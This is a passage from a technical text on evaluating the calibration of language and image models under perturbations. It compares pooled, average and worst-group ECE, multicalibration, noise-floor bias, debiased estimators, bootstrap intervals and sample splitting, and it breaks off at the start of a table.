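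Added text can have a similar effect on language models. *NOVA* (2026) tested models that answer from retrieved passages. Adding passages that contradicted the correct one barely changed average confidence but made calibration much worse. Adding unhelpful passages, whether related or irrelevant, wrongly raised confidence and also harmed calibration.

A stability score can't detect this problem. *Calibration Is Not Enough* measures robustness by asking the same question with ten differently worded instructions. It takes the standard deviation of the confidence for each question, averages over the $N$ questions and subtracts the result from 1:

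$$\text{P-RB} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{Std}\big(\{c_{i,m}\}_{m \in I_i}\big).$$

Here $c_{i,m}$ is the confidence on question $i$ with instruction $m$, and $I_i$ contains only the instructions that led to an answer equivalent to the default answer. Confidences of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 on one question have a standard deviation of 0.08, so the score is 0.92. A model that always reports 0.99 gets the maximum score of 1.

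On PopQA, stated confidence was almost perfectly stable but badly miscalibrated, with a robustness of 0.98 and an ECE of 0.61. The SAPLMA classifier had the best Brier score of the four methods above but a lower robustness of 0.92.

If a new wording changes the model's answer, the formula leaves out the model's confidence in the new answer. That is sensible for testing harmless changes to an instruction, but typos lower accuracy by turning right answers into wrong ones, so the formula excludes the cases that matter most in a perturbation test.

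*Calibration Is Not Enough* therefore also measures sensitivity, which is how much more confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between equivalent ones. In a simulation, an estimator based only on each question's difficulty had an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83, but its sensitivity was 0 because it gave every answer to a question the same confidence. Real methods also had low sensitivity. On PopQA, the highest was 0.25, from asking the model whether its answer is true, and stated confidence scored 0.07.

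To check whether confidence falls when a perturbation causes errors, the tester can take the questions that the model answers correctly when clean and incorrectly when perturbed, and compare its mean confidence on the two versions. If the mean is 0.90 on the clean versions and 0.89 on the perturbed ones, the model's confidence gives almost no warning of the new errors, even if its ECE over the whole cell looks acceptable.

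## Combining the scores: average, per-severity and worst-group calibration error

A test with five perturbation families at two severities has ten cells, so each defense gets ten ECEs. Readers who compare several defenses want fewer numbers. The four common ways to combine the ECEs can rank the defenses differently.

### Four ways to combine the cells

Let $\mathrm{ECE}_{f,s}$ be the ECE of family $f$ at severity $s$, for $F$ families and $S$ severities.

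Pooled ECE comes from putting the answers from all cells into one file and applying the ECE formula once. The other three start from the separate cell scores:

$$\text{average ECE} = \frac{1}{FS}\sum_{f}\sum_{s} \mathrm{ECE}_{f,s}$$

$$\text{ECE at severity } s = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{f} \mathrm{ECE}_{f,s}$$

$$\text{worst-family ECE} = \max_{f}\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} \mathrm{ECE}_{f,s}$$

The last formula averages each family's ECE over its severities and takes the largest average. It is one case of worst-group ECE, the largest ECE over any stated list of groups. If each cell is its own group, this is the worst-cell ECE.

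If a family contains several perturbations, as the blur group in ImageNet-C does, the tester should average within the family first so that families with many members don't dominate the overall average. Missing severity levels can also distort the averages. If paraphrase has no results at the heaviest severity, for example, the average at that level covers fewer families than the averages at other levels, so a severity curve should include only families tested at every level.

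### How pooling hides errors

Suppose a model answers two equal-sized groups of questions, always with confidence 0.7. It gets 50% of one group right and 90% of the other. Overall accuracy is 70%, so pooled ECE is 0, even though confidence is off by 0.20 in both groups. Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2023) give this example in *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks* and prove that ECE is never larger than the error measured within groups.

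For ECE with bins, the proof takes one line. For cell $c$ and bin $m$, let $D_{c,m}$ be the sum of the confidences minus the number of correct answers, which is positive for overconfidence. A cell with $n_c$ answers has $\mathrm{ECE}_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_m |D_{c,m}|$. With $n$ answers in all cells together,

$$\text{pooled ECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_m \Big|\sum_c D_{c,m}\Big| \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_m \sum_c |D_{c,m}| = \sum_c \frac{n_c}{n}\,\mathrm{ECE}_c \;\le\; \max_c \mathrm{ECE}_c.$$

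The first inequality holds because positive and negative values cancel if they are added before taking the absolute value. The two sides are equal only if, in every bin, no cell is overconfident while another is underconfident. The second inequality holds because an average can't exceed its largest term.

The proof holds only if every cell uses the same bin edges. If each cell had its own edges, opposite errors that cancel within one bin of a cell could fall into different pooled bins, and pooled ECE could exceed the average.

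The average in the middle also weights cells by size. When every cell contains the same questions, it equals the plain average. When cells differ in size, the plain average can be lower than pooled ECE. For example, if a cell of 900 answers has an ECE of 0.20 and a cell of 100 answers has an ECE of 0, the plain average is 0.10, but pooled ECE is 0.18.

Cancellation happens in practice too. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, examined a confidence score for the answers of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They took its answers to computer-security questions with confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, and separated those where the model's written reasoning had seriously considered more than one answer:

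| Reasoning | Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considers several answers | 34 | 0.756 | 0.500 | +0.256 |
| Doesn't | 53 | 0.764 | 0.906 | −0.142 |
| All | 87 | 0.761 | 0.747 | +0.014 |

The count of 34 follows from the other figures. Although the sample is small, the three measures differ widely for this bin. The pooled error is 0.014, the size-weighted average is 0.187 and the worst group's error is 0.256.

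Overconfidence on some questions can also cancel underconfidence on others across a whole test set. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) tested Laya, which chooses among options supplied by the user, on 1,065 synthetic questions that a language model had written and labeled. On the 270 questions with 12 options, mean confidence was 0.947 and accuracy was 0.722. On the 681 questions with three to five options, mean confidence was 0.633 and accuracy was 0.687. Pooled ECE was 0.073, while the unweighted average of ECE over four groups was 0.143.

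Part of that difference comes from the weights, because the plain average counts a group of 25 yes-or-no questions as much as the group of 681. But the size-weighted average was also clearly higher than pooled ECE. A group's ECE is never smaller than its signed gap, so the three larger groups alone bring the size-weighted average to at least 0.098.

Using a single temperature for all questions raised Laya's pooled ECE to 0.173, because the groups needed opposite corrections. Using a separate temperature for each group lowered the plain average from 0.143 to 0.073. Software can select the temperature for Laya by counting the options, but it usually can't tell whether a user has reworded a question, so opposite errors in two perturbation families are harder to correct.

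### Evidence from mixed image corruptions

For perturbed images, the evidence of cancellation is less direct. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond Calibration*, study whether answers with the same confidence are equally likely to be right. In its squared-error form, their measure is

$$\text{grouping loss} = \mathbb{E}\big[(Q - C)^2\big],$$

where $Q$ is the probability that the answer to a particular image is correct, and $C$ is the average of $Q$ over all images with the same confidence. ECE measures something else, the distance between confidence and $C$. In the example with two groups at confidence 0.7, ECE is 0, but the grouping loss is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. Recalibration can remove a model's ECE completely and leave its grouping loss unchanged.

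Nobody can observe $Q$ directly, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues sorted images into 15 confidence bins, split each bin into regions according to the network's internal features, and compared accuracy between regions. This gives a lower bound, because it misses differences within a region.

They then compared two versions of ImageNet-C at the highest severity. In one, every image had snow, and in the other, each image had one of 19 corruptions chosen at random. The estimated grouping loss was higher with snow alone.

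In theory, mixing corruptions can't reduce the true grouping loss below the average of the separate corruptions, because the mix keeps the differences within each corruption and adds any differences between them. So either snow is worse than most corruptions, or mixing hid differences that the method could detect under a single corruption. Perez-Lebel and colleagues favor the second explanation. They suggest that one corruption's differences cancel another's, but they call this only an intuition, and snow is the only corruption they tested alone.

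They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary photos, but a substantial amount on corrupted images and on drawings, toys and other unusual versions of the objects. This makes the problem more relevant to perturbation tests, because a model can look uniform on clean inputs and become uneven when the inputs change.

### Showing the direction of the errors

*Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) warns that ECE can severely underestimate the error when overconfident and underconfident answers share a bin. One remedy is to report the two directions separately. *V-ECE* (2026) proves that, for a model choosing between two classes, calibration error is exactly the sum of an overconfident part and an underconfident part. The same is true of ECE with bins. If $O$ is the contribution of the overconfident bins and $U$ that of the underconfident ones, then $\mathrm{ECE} = O + U$ and the signed gap is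 $O - U$, so

$$O = \frac{\mathrm{ECE} + \text{gap}}{2}, \qquad U = \frac{\mathrm{ECE} - \text{gap}}{2}.$$

The 100 answers in the first ECE example had an ECE of 0.12 and a signed gap of +0.08, which gives $O = 0.10$ and $U = 0.02$.

The tester can average $O$ and $U$ over the cells. If only $O$ is large, lowering confidence everywhere may help. If both are large, a single correction may improve calibration on one family and worsen it on another, as the shared temperature did for Laya.

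### Two defenses, two winners

Suppose two defenses train on character noise, formatting and irrelevant context, while word substitution and paraphrase are held out. Every cell has the same number of answers. The ECEs are (invented numbers):

| Family | A, light | A, heavy | A, family | B, light | B, heavy | B, family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character noise (seen) | 0.02 | 0.02 | **0.02** | 0.05 | 0.07 | **0.06** |
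| Formatting (seen) | 0.02 | 0.02 | **0.02** | 0.05 | 0.07 | **0.06** |
| Irrelevant context (seen) | 0.02 | 0.02 | **0.02** | 0.05 | 0.07 | **0.06** |
| Word substitution (held out) | 0.04 | 0.12 | **0.08** | 0.06 | 0.08 | **0.07** |
| Paraphrase (held out) | 0.08 | 0.24 | **0.16** | 0.09 | 0.11 | **0.10** |

Each way of combining these cells serves a different decision:

| Score | A | B | Decision it serves |
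|---|---|---|---|
| Seen average | **0.02** | 0.06 | Whether training worked on its own families |
| Overall average | **0.06** | 0.07 | Which defense to use if all five families are equally common |
| Held-out average | 0.12 | **0.085** | Which defense to expect more from on a new family |
| Held-out average, light | **0.06** | 0.075 | Which to use for new families of mild changes |
| Held-out average, heavy | 0.18 | **0.095** | Which to use for new families of strong changes |
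| Worst family | 0.16 | **0.10** | Which to use if nobody knows how common each family will be |

Defense A has the better overall average because three of the five families come from its training. If the tester added five more seen families, each with an ECE of 0.02 for A and 0.06 for B, A's overall average would fall from 0.06 to 0.04 and B's from 0.07 to 0.065, with no change to either defense.

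A team that knows how its users write can replace the equal weights with real ones. If a share $w$ of the inputs comes from the two held-out families in equal parts, and the rest from the seen ones, the weighted averages are

$$A: \; 0.02 + 0.10\,w, \qquad B: \; 0.06 + 0.025\,w.$$

They are equal at $w = 0.53$. Defense A is better on average when fewer than about half the inputs are word substitutions and paraphrases.

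Pooled ECE could reverse the held-out result, because underconfidence on one family can cancel overconfidence on another. Suppose all the answers fall into one bin and are split equally between the two held-out families. A is underconfident by 0.08 on word substitution and overconfident by 0.16 on paraphrase, while B is overconfident by 0.07 on word substitution and 0.10 on paraphrase. Pooled ECE is then (0.16 − 0.08) / 2 = 0.04 for A and (0.07 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.085 for B. A's pooled ECE is less than half of B's, although B has the lower ECE on both families.

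### Where worst-group reporting comes from

Reporting the worst group's score became prominent through work on accuracy. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained image classifiers to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They pasted the birds onto backgrounds so that most waterbirds appeared over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A network can do well on such data by using the background. With standard training, accuracy on new images was 97.3% on average but 60.0% for the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

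They also trained networks to minimize the largest loss over the four groups instead of the average loss. With early stopping, standard training and this worst-group method had almost the same average accuracy (93.8% and 93.2%), but worst-group accuracy was 6.7% for standard training and 86.0% for the worst-group method.

The choice of the maximum follows from what the tester doesn't know. Suppose future inputs will be some mix of $m$ known groups $P_g$, with unknown shares $q_g$. Sagawa and colleagues show that the highest expected loss over all possible mixes is simply the loss on the worst group:

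$$\max_{q}\; \sum_{g} q_g\, \mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\ell] = \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\ell].$$

This works for expected loss because the loss on a mix is the weighted average of the losses on its groups. The ECE of a mix can differ from the weighted average of its groups' ECEs because errors in different groups can cancel, but the proof above shows that cancellation can only make it lower. So the ECE of any mix is at most the worst-group ECE, and equals it when the mix contains only the worst group.

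For the two defenses, this means that ECE stays at or below 0.16 with A and 0.10 with B, apart from sampling error, however often each of the five families occurs. This assumes that light and heavy versions remain equally common. If their shares can change too, the limits rise to the ECE of the worst cells, 0.24 for A and 0.11 for B. None of these limits apply to an attacker who picks the most harmful perturbation for each question.

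Although the groups in the bird experiment were known during training, a network could reach 100% accuracy on its worst group in the training images but only 60.0% on new images from the same group. Scores on seen perturbation families should therefore come from new questions.

### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues gave the idea of calibration within groups a precise form in 2018. Multicalibration requires a model's confidence to be calibrated within every group on a list, and the groups may overlap. Fedorova and colleagues define the error of group $g$ as

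$$K_2(g) = \sum_{v} \mathbb{P}\big(\hat{P} = v \mid g\big)\,\Big(v - \mathbb{P}\big(\text{correct} \mid \hat{P} = v,\, g\big)\Big)^2,$$

where $v$ runs over the confidence values the model uses. This is the calibration term of the Brier score, computed within one group.

Because the gaps are squared, the result is not on the same scale as ECE. With the same confidence values as bins, the group's ECE lies between the two limits in

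$$K_2(g) \le \mathrm{ECE}_g \le \sqrt{K_2(g)}.$$

A group error of 0.04 therefore means an ECE of at least 0.04 and at most 0.20.

A model is multicalibrated to within $\alpha$ if $K_2(g) \le \alpha / \mu(g)$ for every group, where $\mu(g)$ is the group's share of all inputs. The condition is looser for small groups. With $\alpha = 0.001$, a group containing half the inputs can have an error of 0.002, equivalent to a constant gap of 0.045, while a group with 2% of the inputs can have an error of 0.05, equivalent to a constant gap of 0.22. A rare perturbation family could therefore meet the condition despite very poor calibration, so a tester who wants the same standard for every family should compare the group errors directly.

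Overlapping groups are useful because one question can be a paraphrase, heavily altered and about arithmetic at the same time. A defense may handle paraphrases and arithmetic well but fail on paraphrased arithmetic. With five families and two severities, the tester can form 17 groups: five families, two severities and ten combinations. The family and severity groups can't raise the maximum error, because a group's pooled error never exceeds that of its worst part. The maximum therefore equals the error of one of the ten combinations, which are the smallest groups and have the scores most affected by chance.

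Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, reported both the mean and the maximum over groups for language models. They had Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B write biographies of people from a set of 8,541, split the texts into single claims and labeled each claim true or false. They formed 77 overlapping groups from attributes of the people and pairs of attributes. One of their confidence scores was the share of additional biographies that contained the same claim. For Llama, the squared errors of this score were:

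| Correction | All claims | Mean over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32291 | 0.33352 | 0.42343 |
| Platt scaling | 0.00022 | 0.00636 | 0.05791 |
| Platt scaling with group information | 0.00015 | 0.00111 | 0.00628 |

Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to turn scores into probabilities, almost eliminated the overall calibration error, but the error in the worst group was still about 263 times as large. Squaring the errors exaggerates this difference. If confidence were off by a constant amount, it would be off by 0.24 in the worst group and 0.015 overall, a ratio of 16. Adding a term for each group to the curve removed most of the remaining group error.

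Fedorova and colleagues reported the same two summaries in October 2026 for Qwen3-8B's answers to four sets of questions. Their groups were topics that a program found by sorting questions by meaning. They compared one correction for all answers with a correction that used the topics:

| Question set | Topics scored | Shared correction: mean | Shared correction: worst | Topic correction: mean | Topic correction: worst |
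|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 39 | 0.011 | 0.061 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| MMLU-Pro | 42 | 0.027 | 0.133 | 0.015 | 0.066 |
| TriviaQA | 27 | 0.022 | 0.084 | 0.014 | 0.046 |
| PopQA | 34 | 0.041 | 0.436 | 0.009 | 0.090 |

On PopQA, the shared correction had a mean topic error of 0.041, but the ECE in the worst topic was between 0.44 and 0.66. Reporting only the mean would have hidden a topic where confidence was nearly useless.

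Both the topic and biography corrections require each input's group label, which is usually unavailable for perturbation families. Another experiment by Fedorova and colleagues suggests a partial solution. They corrected confidence using only features of the model's written reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty. The worst-topic error still fell from 0.061 to 0.029 on MMLU and from 0.436 to 0.192 on PopQA.

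Software could check such features under any perturbation. But the data used to fit the correction included questions from the same topics, so this wasn't a test on held-out groups.

### The case against the maximum, and some replies

The maximum depends on a single family, which may be unusual. Suppose the tester adds a third held-out family that reverses every third word, and A's ECE on it is 0.30 while B's is 0.35. A now has the lower worst-family ECE, although B is better on word substitution and paraphrase, and hardly anyone writes with reversed words. Sagawa and colleagues warn of the same problem in training, where preparing a model for too broad a set of possibilities can make it too pessimistic.

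The odd family may also have wrong labels. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* points out that a group with many wrong labels can distort worst-group training, because the model either fits those labels or keeps a high loss on that group. In a perturbation test, an edit that changes the correct answer makes the original label wrong, so the family with the most such edits is more likely to have the highest ECE. The tester should review the questions in the worst family again before blaming the defense.

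The maximum also depends on the list of families. Adding a family can never lower it, so a defense tested on twelve families tends to look worse than one tested on five. Splitting a family can also raise it, and merging families can lower it. If the tester merged word substitution and paraphrase into one "rewording" family and averaged their cells, A's worst-family ECE would fall from 0.16 to 0.12. Results from two reports are comparable only if both use the same families, defined the same way.

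But averages depend on the list of families too, and they are easier to improve artificially. A team can lower an average by adding families that its defense handles well, as in the example with five extra seen families, while the maximum stays at least as high. The maximum is also the only one of the four scores that is an upper bound on ECE for every mix of the tested families.

Reporting a high quantile reduces the influence of an odd family. With ten held-out families, for example, the tester could report the second-highest ECE. But this score stays the same whether the highest ECE is 0.30 or 0.90, and the family it leaves out may be a common one on which the defense fails. With only two or three held-out families, a quantile has little meaning.

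The mean of the worst few is a compromise. With the family scores sorted from highest to lowest,

$$\text{mean of the worst } k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{ECE}_{(j)}.$$

The average of the $k$ largest family calibration errors equals the maximum when $k$ is 1 and the average over all families when $k$ is the number of families. It is also the highest weighted average possible when no family makes up more than $1/k$ of the inputs. If a team is sure that no family will account for more than half of the inputs, $k = 2$ is the right choice.

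Here is how the three scores respond to the family with reversed words:

| Score | A, two held-out families | B, two held-out families | A, with reversed words | B, with reversed words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.16 | **0.10** | **0.30** | 0.35 |
| Second highest | 0.08 | **0.07** | 0.16 | **0.10** |
| Mean of the worst two | 0.12 | **0.085** | 0.23 | **0.225** |

The odd family reverses the ranking by maximum score and makes the means of the two worst scores almost equal. B still ranks better by the second-highest score.

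Printing every cell lets readers weight the scores themselves. Someone who considers reversed words irrelevant can leave them out, and someone whose users mostly paraphrase can give paraphrases more weight. A text benchmark with ten or twenty cells needs only a small table, and the 75 cells of ImageNet-C can go in an appendix.

A full table of scores lets a team emphasize whichever comparison favors its defense, so the team should choose its main scores and its list of families before it sees any results. For a claim about unseen perturbations, sensible main scores are the average across held-out families and the score for the worst held-out family, reported with that family's name.

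## Keeping sampling error out of the worst-case figure

A perfectly calibrated model almost never gets an ECE of zero. The accuracy in each bin will usually be a little above or below the confidence by chance, and ECE counts both as error. Taking the largest ECE over many cells then selects the cell where chance added the most error. A defense that is perfectly calibrated on every family can therefore have a worst-case ECE of 0.10.

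### How a perfect model gets an ECE of 0.067

Suppose a model answers the 300 questions in a cell with confidences very close to 0.7, and each answer has a 70% chance of being right. The tester sorts the answers by confidence into ten bins of 30. The true ECE is zero, but a bin rarely has exactly 21 right answers. The accuracy in a bin has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 30} = 0.084$. A normally distributed number differs from its mean by about 0.8 standard deviations on average, so the average gap between accuracy and confidence is about 0.067, which is also the expected value of the measured ECE.

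For $M$ equally filled bins, $n$ answers and accuracy $a$, the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model is about

$$\text{noise floor} \approx 0.8\,\sqrt{\frac{M\,a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

The absolute value causes this bias. Without it, bins with too many right answers would cancel bins with too few. Accuracy, the signed confidence gap and the Brier score are plain averages over answers, so they don't have this bias.

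The maximum adds a second bias. A calibrated cell's ECE varies around 0.067 with a standard deviation of 0.016, and the largest of 20 independent cells lies, on average, almost 1.9 standard deviations above the mean:

| Questions per cell | Expected ECE of one cell | Standard deviation | Expected largest of 20 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.067 | 0.016 | 0.097 |
| 3,000 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.031 |

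Ten times as many questions reduce every figure by a factor of about three.

The bias shrinks when the model is miscalibrated, because chance then rarely reverses the direction of a gap between confidence and accuracy. If the model's confidence were 0.8 and its accuracy 0.7, its expected ECE with 300 questions would be 0.110 instead of the true 0.100. A perfectly calibrated defense and one that is off by 0.10 would therefore score about 0.067 and 0.110, a difference of 0.043, which is less than half the true difference.

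*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern in simulations based on real image classifiers, and showed that it can lead to a poor choice of recalibration method. Out of three methods, ordinary ECE picked the one with the lowest estimated true error for only three of ten classifiers, while a less biased version of ECE picked it for seven.

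Reusing the same questions in every cell changes the second step. A question that the model gets wrong by chance in one cell will often be wrong in the others too, so the cells' ECEs rise and fall together. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the expected largest of 20 is about 0.088 instead of 0.097. If the perturbations changed nothing, every cell would have the same ECE and the maximum would add no bias. The noise floor of 0.067 would still be there, and averaging over cells would remove little of the remaining sampling error, because all 20 cells use the same 300 questions.

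### Fewer bins, or equally filled ones

The simplest way to lower the noise floor is to use fewer bins. In the 300-question cell, it falls from 0.067 with ten bins to 0.047 with five and 0.021 with one. But errors in opposite directions can cancel inside a wide bin. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that binning never increases the true calibration error and can remove nearly all of it from the measurement. They measured an error of about 0.02 for a recalibrated ImageNet classifier with 15 bins, and at least twice that with more bins. The test set had 25,000 images, so the noise floor was very low.

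The choice of bins also matters. Most calibration studies use bins of equal width, such as 0.9 to 1. Many models put most of their answers in the top bin, so the lower bins hold only a few answers each and their accuracies are unreliable. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of answers, gave consistently lower bias for all three binned measures they tested. Estimates from equal-mass bins are still biased upward for a calibrated model. The bin edges also differ from cell to cell, so pooled ECE may exceed the cells' average ECE.

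Roelofs and colleagues also propose a way to choose the number of bins. The tester starts with two equal-mass bins and keeps increasing the number as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next more confident one. This assumes that more confident answers are right more often, so any fall in accuracy must be noise. They set aside changes in the input distribution when arguing for this assumption, but a perturbation test makes such changes deliberately. If heavy typos make a model's most confident answers its least accurate ones, this method would stop at a few wide bins and could hide the failure. It is therefore safer on clean questions than on held-out families.

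### Subtracting the expected noise

A debiased estimator subtracts the part of the error that chance would produce. It works with squared gaps, for which the correction is simple:

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\left[\big(\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\big)^2 - \frac{\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\big(1-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\big)}{|B_m|-1}\right].$$

If a bin holds 30 answers with mean confidence 0.70 and 24 are right, the squared gap is $0.10^2 = 0.0100$. Subtracting the correction, $0.16/29 = 0.0055$, leaves 0.0045. A bin with exactly 21 right answers has no gap and contributes −0.0072. For a perfectly calibrated model, these positive and negative contributions average to zero.

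The debiased formula comes from weather forecasting. Kumar and colleagues show that to estimate the squared error to within half of its value, it needs a sample that grows roughly with the square root of the number of bins, while the uncorrected formula needs one that grows in proportion to the number of bins.

The result is a squared error, so a tester has to take the square root to put it on a scale like ECE's. Kumar and colleagues also offer a correction for ordinary ECE, which worked well in their experiments, but they have no proof for it. Negative totals should stay negative until the tester has averaged the cells, because replacing them with zero brings back part of the bias. Debiasing can't recover errors that cancel within a bin.

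Debiasing each cell's score does not correct the maximum. For 20 independent, perfectly calibrated cells of 300 questions each, the square root of the largest debiased score is about 0.08, compared with 0.12 before debiasing. Each debiased score is right on average, but the highest score here is the one with the largest positive error.

Roelofs and colleagues found that the debiased estimator had less bias than their own method for perfectly calibrated models, but more bias on realistic model outputs, especially in small samples. Both had less bias than ordinary ECE.

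### Measuring without bins

Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, avoid bins by using the Kuiper statistic. The tester sorts the $n$ answers by confidence and keeps a running total. Each answer scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and the tester adds this score minus the answer's confidence, divided by $n$, to the total. The statistic is the highest value of the total minus the lowest, counting the starting value of zero.

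For the 100 answers in the first ECE example, the running total is +0.02 after the lowest confidence bin, −0.01 after the middle one and −0.08 after the highest. Calculated from these points alone, the statistic is 0.02 − (−0.08) = 0.10, which is the total overconfidence in the upper two bins. The ECE is 0.12 because it also includes the underconfidence in the lowest bin. For a model that is overconfident at every level, the two measures agree apart from noise.

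The Kuiper statistic also has a noise floor, but Guy and colleagues give a simple formula for it. The standard deviation of the final total for a perfectly calibrated model is

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i(1-c_i)},$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and the expected statistic is at most about $1.6\,\sigma$. For the 300-question cell, $\sigma$ is 0.026 and the noise floor is about 0.042, which is lower than ECE's 0.067.

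To compare many groups, Guy and colleagues divide each group's statistic by its own $\sigma$ before taking the maximum. They then multiply the result by the $\sigma$ of the whole population, which puts it back on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a group of 3,000 answers has a statistic of 0.03 and a group of 100 has 0.09, both with confidence around 0.7 (invented numbers). After the division, the large group has the higher value, 3.6. The small group's value is only 2.0, not far above the 1.6 that a perfect model could produce, even though its original statistic was three times as large. In their experiments, the maximum became noisy when they left out this division.

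The division is most useful when groups differ greatly in size, as topics do. It makes less difference in a perturbation test where every cell contains the same questions. The division also makes a small group's errors count for less, so a rare family with very poor calibration may not show up as the worst. Guy and colleagues correct for some groups being noisier than others, but not for the number of groups, so the maximum of the divided scores still tends to rise as the tester adds groups.

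### Resampling whole questions

The bootstrap estimates how much a score would vary from sample to sample. The tester draws 300 questions at random from the 300 in the test, allowing repeats, recalculates the score, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

Each time the tester draws a question, they must include its clean version and every perturbed version. Drawing the versions separately would treat 20 versions of one question as 20 unrelated questions. If the correlation between cells is 0.5, this would make the standard error of the average ECE over 20 cells about three times too small. Drawing whole questions also gives an interval for the change from clean to perturbed, since both scores come from the same questions.

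The bootstrap measures variation in ECE but adds to its bias, because each resample adds new sampling error to the error already in the data. For the perfectly calibrated 300-question cell, the true ECE is zero, but the original estimate is about 0.067 and the resampled ones average about 0.094. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* reports an ECE of 0.037 for the smallest model on 300 clean questions, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.08. The added bias probably explains why that interval extends much further above the estimate than below it.

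In *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error*, Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024) found that bootstrap intervals contain the true error less often than they should, especially when that error is small. They built an alternative interval from the debiased squared error, accounting for its different behavior in calibrated and miscalibrated models. If this interval includes zero, a developer may say that the model is indistinguishable from a calibrated one on the test data. This claim is modest because it is easy to satisfy with a small test set.

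### Choosing the worst family on one half and scoring it on the other

Sample splitting removes the bias that comes from picking the maximum. The tester divides the questions into two halves, finds the family with the highest ECE on one half, and reports that family's ECE on the other. Chance errors that made the family look worst in the first half don't carry over to the second, as long as all copies of a question stay in the same half.

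But splitting barely helps with ordinary ECE. Each half of the 300-question cell has only 150 questions, so its noise floor rises from 0.067 to 0.094, nearly as high as the 0.097 that splitting was meant to avoid. The same happens with 3,000 questions, where the result is 0.030 instead of 0.031. Splitting is worthwhile with the debiased squared error, because both biases disappear and a perfect model scores zero on average.

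The tester may still pick the wrong family using the first half of the data. The reported score is then an unbiased estimate of that family's error, but on average it is somewhat lower than the true worst-family error. Halving the data also widens the intervals. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results recovers some precision. If the halves disagree about which family is worst, the report should name both.

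### Intervals that hold for every family at once

If a tester calculates a separate 95% interval for each of 20 independent cells, the chance that at least one misses the true value is $1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$. Simultaneous intervals are wide enough that all 20 contain their true values 95% of the time. The simplest way to get them is to divide the 5% error rate by 20 and calculate 99.75% intervals, which are about 1.5 times as wide. When the cells share questions, the tester can get narrower intervals from the bootstrap. For each resample, the tester records the largest deviation over all cells, measured in standard errors. The 95th percentile of these values, multiplied by each cell's standard error, gives the distance from the estimate to either end of that cell's interval.

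To put an upper limit on the worst-family error, a tester can calculate an ordinary 95% upper limit for each family and report the highest. This works because the limit for the truly worst family is at or above that family's true error rate at least 95% of the time, and the highest limit can't be lower than that one. Simultaneous intervals are necessary if the tester also wants to say which families a defense fails on.

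This reasoning holds only if the interval for each family is valid. Widening the intervals doesn't correct the bias of ECE, so the tester should build the intervals around a debiased score.

### A rise of 0.030 that might be zero

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* audits small models that choose among fixed options, and shows how little a typical test can establish. The audit used three datasets of 300 items and five perturbations: typos in 5%, 10% or 20% of the longer content words, an added irrelevant sentence, and text without capitals or punctuation. It counts these as five families, although the three typo rates are severities of one family. Its perturbation results apparently come from only 150 items per dataset, since every reported change in accuracy is a multiple of 1/150.

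With 20% typos on e-SNLI, the dataset about how two sentences relate, the smallest model's ECE rose by 0.030 (interval −0.02 to 0.09) and its accuracy fell by 0.100. The fall in accuracy is about three standard errors, so it is clearly real, but the rise in ECE may be sampling error.

But the result doesn't show that calibration survived. If the model's confidence had stayed the same while its accuracy fell by 0.100, ECE would have risen by at least about 0.05, which is also inside the interval. The result is compatible both with a model that lowered its confidence by the right amount and with one that didn't change it. Part of the measured rise may also come from the noise floor, because $a(1-a)$ grows as accuracy falls from 0.86 towards 0.76. For a perfectly calibrated model, this alone would raise ECE by roughly 0.01. A team can claim at most that 20% typos probably raised this model's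 ECE by less than 0.09 on this dataset.

The audit gives 30 such changes for the smallest model, across three datasets, two question formats and five perturbations. Only one interval clearly excludes zero. With 10% typos on HANS, which tests whether models rely on shared words, ECE rose by 0.060, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.10. Among 30 intervals at the 95% level, one or two would exclude zero by chance even if no perturbation had any effect. Simultaneous intervals, which account for all 30 comparisons together, would be about 1.6 times as wide, and this one would then include zero.

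The audit concluded that HANS hurt calibration more than surface noise did, and the evidence for this is very strong for the smallest model. On unperturbed HANS questions, the model's mean confidence was 0.876 and its accuracy was 0.663, a gap of 0.213, or about eight standard errors. The largest rise from any perturbation was 0.069.

For the larger models, the conclusion depends on what the audit compares. It sets the level of ECE on HANS against the changes caused by perturbations, but a level includes the whole noise floor, while a change subtracts most of it. A fairer comparison subtracts the ECE on the ordinary e-SNLI questions:

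| Model | ECE on e-SNLI | ECE on HANS | Difference |
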